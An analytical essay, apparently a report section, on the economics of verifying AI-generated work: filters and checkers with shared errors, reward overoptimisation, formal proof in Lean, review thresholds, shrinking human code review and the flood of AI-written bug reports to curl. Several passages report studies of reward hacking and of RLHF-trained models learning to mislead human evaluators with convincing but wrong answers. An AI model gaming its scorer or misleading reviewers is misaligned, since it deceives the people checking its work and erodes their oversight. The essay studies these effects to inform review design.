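The filters in the second and third rows both pass 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, so they would score the same on an ordinary test. The filter with independent errors passes subtle and obvious failures at the same rate. The filter that shares the checker's errors passes 80 subtle failures and 10 obvious ones. It saves just as much reading, but it raises the checker's false acceptance rate on the remaining candidates from 10% to 71%.

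In the last row, the filter selects candidates by how convincing they look. It passes 90% of the subtly bad candidates, none of the obviously bad ones and only 60% of the good ones, because some good candidates are clumsily written. The checker reads less than with no filter but gets worse results. In general, a filter lowers the final precision if, among the candidates the checker would accept, it passes a larger share of the bad ones than of the good ones.

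A team can find out which kind of filter it has by comparing the checker's false acceptance rate on bad candidates that passed the filter with its rate on bad candidates drawn at random. A large gap means that the filter and the checker share errors, so repeating the same kind of review helps little. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI systems missed it, but OSVERIFY found it. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that changing the method of review can help more than adding another round.

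### When a higher score stops meaning a better candidate

The argument that extra candidates can't hurt a picker assumed that a candidate with a higher score is always worth more on average. If the score is a *proxy*, meaning it only stands in for quality, this can be false among the highest scores. AI researchers call the result *overoptimisation* or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for high scores from the imitating models, the large model's score rose at first, then fell.

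Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the fall happens. Suppose good candidates' scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and bad candidates' scores follow one with $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above its mean. With few candidates, the difference in means decides which group has the top scorer. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, even if its mean is lower. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough turning point:

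$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_g-\mu_b)^2}{2(\sigma_b-\sigma_g)^2}\right).$$

If good candidates score one point higher than bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is about 3,000 candidates when the bad ones' standard deviation is 1.25 and about seven when it is 1.5. The formula leaves out the base rate, and the best bad candidate catches up sooner if good ones are rare. Beyond the turning point, the chance of picking a good candidate falls towards zero as candidates are added. The ROC curve's slope is zero at the strict end, so the ceiling on precision is also zero.

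Real scores often have this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models, wrong answers' scores often varied more. The researchers also tested a rule that fits two bell curves to the scores as they come in and stops generating answers once the estimated turning point has passed. The rule needs no labels and raised accuracy on the problems where overoptimisation occurred.

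A flawed proxy doesn't always harm selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate, which leaves the ranking intact. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Two candidates per task are enough to show the initial direction, but not what happens with a thousand.

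Training the filter on more human judgements improves it only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study scorers trained on pairs of answers, with the one people prefer marked in each pair. They prove that the best achievable gain grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from a thousand relevant pairs to a million would raise the limit by only about 41%. Their experimental results fitted this curve closely, though the preferences came from a large AI model instead of people.

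Another remedy, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to mark down answers that are unlike the scorer's training data. This seems reasonable for school mathematics, but in a search for discoveries it could mark down good ideas because they are new.

### Candidates trained to win approval

Developers also train models on the same kinds of score, so selection can happen before any candidate reaches the filter. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on a scoring checklist for medical answers reached its best true score, 31.2%, after about 240 training steps. The true score then fell while the checklist score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more extreme case in legal reasoning. After training, the model's answers cited more sources, used more legal phrasing and were 86 words longer, but its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions,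 it newly got 141 wrong and four right.

Such candidates could mislead people as well as automatic scorers. The best-known test of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using a reward model that imitates their ratings. The researchers gave people up to three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and up to ten minutes to judge each computer program. They compared the same small models before and after RLHF.

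| Task and training signal | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more likely to be correct, and people didn't spend less effort on them. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programming signal was close to a filter that has the same errors as the checker. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between actual correctness and people's verdicts was only 0.49.

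Later work has weakened the evidence from the story experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which was too little to settle the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound convincing instead. When they supplied the full story and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only the version with the general reward model, and they did not rerun the human study. The programming experiment had milder faults of the same kind, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

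Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. They are better evidence of what happens when a scorer lacks the information to judge correctness and so can reward only plausibility. A filter that sees a patch but not the bug report also lacks that information. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

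In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Formal proof as a filter

A formal proof checker such as Lean rejects a bad argument however persuasive it sounds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved five problems in the set and made 172 attempts at others without solving any. No mathematician had to read the failed attempts. The computing for all the attempts, including the successful ones, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

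This convenience requires the AI system to write everything out. An AI model's 18-page solution to Erdős's unit distance problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A filter that accepts only Lean proofs will therefore discard some correct ideas that a model couldn't formalise within its budget, which lowers $t$. Lean surely has bugs too, but Epoch AI expects them to cause very few false acceptances.

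People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. Some were mistranslations. Others followed the source but left out a condition that mathematicians take for granted, and in some the source was wrong. Problem 978 on Bloom's site needed several extra conditions, which people noticed only when they tried to formalise it.

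Faulty statements make up a larger share of proved results than of the problems attempted, because a mistake often makes a problem easy. Suppose 40 of 1,000 open problems have faulty statements, and an AI system can settle half of those but only 1% of the sound ones. It will produce about 30 valid proofs, 20 of them about the wrong statement. When people at Google DeepMind inspect what their prover has proved or disproved in the collection, they mostly find faulty statements. They use these findings to clean up the collection, and AI tools now help compare each statement with its source. Jiang and colleagues caution that a learned score for how well two statements match can reduce the amount of reviewing but cannot establish that they mean the same thing.

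This review takes far less work than refereeing proofs. A statement may be only a few lines long, though a reader must also check the definitions behind it. One review serves every later attempt at the problem. It also helps to write the statement before anyone has an answer to defend. The collection already held statements of the Jacobian conjecture and of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere when solutions appeared in 2026, so people could confirm both results against wording written before them. OpenAI likewise used the collection's statement for its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an external force.

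Lean can't check whether a result is new or important. Checking novelty still requires a literature search. People can judge much of the importance in advance by choosing the problems, as Bloom did for FrontierMath Erdős. But when an AI system invents its own conjectures, someone has to judge whether each theorem matters. Jiang and colleagues also list clarity of explanation and proper credit for earlier work as needing separate assessment.

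### Which candidates to send to a person

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so some candidates need a person and others may not. Suppose the filter gives a candidate a probability $q$ of being good. As before, accepting a good candidate brings a benefit $B$, accepting a bad one does harm $L$, and a review costs $c$. If the person makes no mistakes, a review is worth $qB-c$. Rejecting unread is worth nothing, and accepting unread is worth $qB-(1-q)L$. Review is the best of the three when

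$$\frac{c}{B}<q<1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

Below this range the candidate isn't promising enough to read, and above it a mistake is too unlikely to justify the reading. The range shrinks from both ends as the person's time becomes more expensive, and vanishes when $c$ reaches $BL/(B+L)$. At or above that value, the filter should decide everything. A person who makes mistakes adds less, so the range is narrower. The table uses $B=100$ and $L=400$, and the fallible checker accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones.

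| Cost of a review | Range to review, perfect checker | Range to review, fallible checker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% to 99% | 35% to 96% |
| 40 | 40% to 90% | 62% to 86% |
| 64 | 64% to 84% | none |
| 80 | none | none |

A team with a fixed number of reviewing hours can raise $c$ in the formula until the queue fits those hours. The team must measure the checker's error rates on candidates that have passed the filter, because shared errors can make those rates much worse than usual.

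The rule also needs real probabilities, and most filters give only a ranking. A team can convert scores into probabilities by having people grade a random sample at each level. The top level needs particular care because overoptimisation causes harm there, and the rule would accept those candidates unread.

Such audits can also be economical. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method for establishing at the lowest cost whether the share of good items in a population is at one level or another, for example whether a coding agent's accepted patches are reliable enough. For each item, SCALE decides whether to use an AI judge, a person, or the AI judge followed by a person if the judge's report leaves enough doubt. It stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, it relied almost entirely on people when their time was cheap and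 almost entirely on the AI judge when their time was very expensive. Between those extremes, it cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper. If nobody knows how often the AI judge errs, people and the judge must first grade the same pilot sample.

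## When one person generates and another must check

A team that pays for both the AI system and the reviews can stop generating candidates when the reviews cost more than they bring in. A stranger who sends a bug report to a software project, or a proof to a mathematician, has less reason to stop, because someone else does the checking.

Suppose a sender believes that a candidate has a chance $q$ of being good. Producing and sending it costs $c_{\text{send}}$, and the sender gets a reward $R$ if it turns out to be good. The receiver spends $c_{\text{check}}$ on checking it and gains $B$ if it is good. The sender submits, and the receiver wants to read, when

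$$q>\frac{c_{\text{send}}}{R}\quad\text{(sender)},\qquad q>\frac{c_{\text{check}}}{B}\quad\text{(receiver)}.$$

AI can push the sender's cutoff close to zero without changing the receiver's.

In a hypothetical software project, a sponsor pays $500 for each real security flaw that someone reports. Checking a report takes an hour and a real flaw is worth ten hours of work to the project, so a report is worth checking only if it has at least a 10% chance of being real. People could send 1,000 different reports a month. Their average chance of being real is 5%, and the share of reports with a chance above $q$ is $(1-q)^{19}$.

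| Cost of writing a report | Sender's cutoff | Reports sent | Real flaws among them | Base rate | Net value to the project if it checks all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 135 | 20 | 14.5% | +61 hours |
| $5 | 1% | 826 | 49 | 6% | −335 hours |

When reports become easier to write, the project receives more than twice as many reports of real flaws, but it would lose more than it gains by checking every report. If it has only 135 hours a month, it can read 135 reports at random and find about eight real flaws, down from 20. The other 691 reports would take another five months to check, even if no more arrived. The project could instead spend ten minutes on each report, but it would make more mistakes.

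If the project discards reports it hasn't read and senders know this, the weakest reports stop being worth sending, which partly limits the number of reports. In this example, the queue settles at about 490 reports a month, and the project finds 11 real flaws. The risk of being ignored deters senders as a fee would, though nobody collects any money, and it affects senders of good reports too.

### More code, thinner review

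The sender and the receiver can also be colleagues. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged.) Developers' own changes counted towards the target, but their reviews of other people's changes did not.

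By April 2026, pull requests per active developer at the company had risen from 21 to 44 a month. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so reviewers weren't doing less work. But the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

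The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise, although reverts per developer did increase, more slowly than pull requests. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence of how good the reviews were, because a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. We can't tell from the data whether the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, the old human reviews caught few serious bugs in the first place, or the bugs hadn't surfaced yet.

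Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). A shortage of reviewers could produce this gap, but so could slow testing or many small changes that don't add up to a release. The figures do not measure the quality of review.

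Public code shows a similar but less regular pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

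*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects. Most closed without any explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Bug reports to curl

The best-documented case of strangers sending AI-written work to a project is that of curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the reports it receives in *The pressure* and earlier blog posts. From 2019 the project offered rewards for finding security flaws, and it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports identified real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed this largely on AI-written reports, although he also wondered whether researchers had already found the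 easy flaws.

False reports had become harder to dismiss as well as more common. CoClaw, a website that retells the story, cites Stenberg's estimate that a report typically occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability it finds. If 5% are real, it spends 30 to 240 hours.

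Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to another platform. Reports dropped sharply, but nobody could say which change was responsible. When curl returned to the old platform in March, still without rewards, the volume doubled again, but this time the reports were good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmed share back at 15% to 16% and noted signs of AI in nearly every report.

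Curl's base rate fell as the model predicts, then recovered, but the overload got worse. The project was now receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false report, because the team has to write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports. Curl refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Since 26 October it has asked people to post minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them, although this also lets attackers read them.

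In November an automated scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The team assessed nine reports for each vulnerability, but only 1.1 for each real problem of any kind. Stenberg wrote that reconsidering taking part might be reasonable if the findings stayed this trivial. But in September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and a project that had refused the scanner's reports might have missed it.

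### Proofs sent to mathematicians

First Proof, which tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished problems, began in February 2026 with an open call. Anyone could send answers to ten problems, and the organisers did not check how people had produced their answers or grade them formally. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who estimated that AI models had solved perhaps eight of the ten but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some answers overstated the published results they cited, or contained a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

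*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers required more of the senders in the second round. Each system had to use publicly available models, solve the problems without further human input and log its work. The organisers ran every system themselves and allowed each system only one answer per problem, of at most 12 pages. They accepted only four systems, which kept the total to 39 answers. The referees often found that an answer set out the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones.

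These limits probably kept out some good proofs. In the first round, OpenAI and Google solved about eight problems between them, while everyone using public models solved three. The companies may have used unreleased models, which the second round did not allow. For people who couldn't meet the rules, the organisers planned a separate set of problems with public discussion and no formal grading.

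In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog in September 2026, the mathematician Henry Cohn warned about unchecked AI output. According to Nie and colleagues' summary, he said that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community. OpenAI's release the following month left much of the checking to others, since about half of its manuscripts were unverified. By contrast, according to a Forbes report quoted on Slashdot, OpenAI's August release covered ten old problems, cost $2,000 to produce and came with a machine-checkable certificate for every result.

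### Is checking becoming the scarce input?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because verification depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, work that anyone can automate sells for little more than the price of the computing. Profits go to whoever can supply what is still scarce, such as reliable data on what is true, proof of origin, and insurance against bad results.

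Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* also reports the argument that companies under competitive pressure may release work before anyone has properly checked it, which builds up hidden risk. It adds that the supply of checkers may shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing the simpler kinds of it, and AI is taking over those entry-level jobs. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's related view that slow human proofs in mathematics have valuable side effects, such as helping researchers develop expertise.

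AI can also reduce the work of checking. Nie and colleagues' filter roughly halved the number of bad proofs that people would have to read, and formal proof removes the need to referee the steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers covered most pull requests within months. But Catalini and his co-authors argue that an AI checker may share the assumptions of the AI that did the work, and if it does, its approval gives false confidence.

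The time saved by easier checking must also exceed the time added by growing volume. At that company, the number of pull requests with at least one human review rose about 2.4-fold despite the automation. At curl, AI has made one part of checking much easier. Reports now often include a *reproducer*, a script that triggers the bug, and Stenberg says that producing one used to be complicated but now takes a prompt or two. But he finds that AI systems are still bad at judging whether a bug is a security problem and how serious it is, as human reporters often are. Human time therefore seems most likely to be the limit when someone must judge importance or responsibility, and least likely when a machine can run a decisive test.

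### Making senders pay

In the software project example, a fee of $45 per report would bring the sender's cutoff back to 10%. So would a $50 deposit that the project returns if the flaw is real, or cutting the reward from $500 to $50. The deposit is easier on good senders than the fee, because someone with an 80% chance of being right loses $10 on average instead of $45.

Each of these would deter reports of about 30 real flaws along with the weak reports. Finding those flaws would take 691 hours, or 23 hours each, which is too much if a flaw is worth ten hours. If a flaw were worth 100 hours, those reports would be worth checking, and the project would do better to hire reviewers than to discourage senders.

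Fees and deposits also work only on senders who know how likely their reports are to be valid. Someone who believes an AI system's false report of a flaw will willingly pay a deposit, and will learn of the mistake only by losing it. curl considered a small entrance fee but decided against it. Stenberg expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would deter some people with legitimate reports. A deposit can likewise deter legitimate reporters who are short of money, and it punishes honest senders whenever the receiver wrongly rejects a good report.

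Ending curl's rewards is the closest thing to a real test of changing the sender's incentives, but the result is hard to interpret. Reports fell, then rose past their old level even without rewards. Their quality improved, but AI models also improved, which may explain the change. Other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable flood of reports, so money can't have been the whole cause. Ending rewards is most likely to drive away skilled researchers who look for flaws for a living.

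A cap makes senders do the first round of selection. If each sender in the example has ten possible reports and may send only one, the project gets 100 reports, about 14% of them real if senders can tell which is best. The most productive senders lose out, since they may have several good reports. Caps also fail if people can open new accounts, as they did to get around curl's bans, according to LWN. First Proof avoided this by choosing its entrants. curl's closure in July was in effect a cap of zero, which would have blocked urgent reports along with worthless ones.

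Screening reports by the sender's reputation puts no burden on honest regulars, but most people who report a flaw to curl have never reported one there before. A receiver who trusts only known names will miss good newcomers and can still be fooled. In December 2023, a sender with a decent record on the reporting platform described a memory error in curl that did not exist. Stenberg read the code three times before asking where the error was supposed to be. Asking senders to declare their use of AI worked even worse. LWN reports that people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

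Requiring evidence with each submission has the best record. In early 2026, false security reports were overwhelming the curl project, but AI-written pull requests were manageable because the project could run about 200 automated test jobs on each one before anyone read it. For security reports, Stenberg's guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* asks for a reproducer, a suggested patch and a short explanation in the sender's own words. If the sender leaves out the reproducer, the team has to write one.

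Such evidence can remain useful even when AI makes it easy to produce, because a working reproducer is hard to make for a bug that doesn't exist. But it establishes only what it tests. The 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner came with reproducers, but 40 didn't describe a vulnerability. Requiring evidence also excludes people who have noticed a real problem but can't reproduce it on demand, such as a user whose program fails once a month. Requiring a formal version of every AI-written proof would likewise exclude some proofs that an expert could confirm in an afternoon.

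The companies that build the AI systems can also pay for the checking directly. First Proof has received unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Howlett reports that the organisers planned to hire referees partly with such money. A fixed donation deters neither good submissions nor bad ones, and it pays for more checking only if more qualified people are available to hire.
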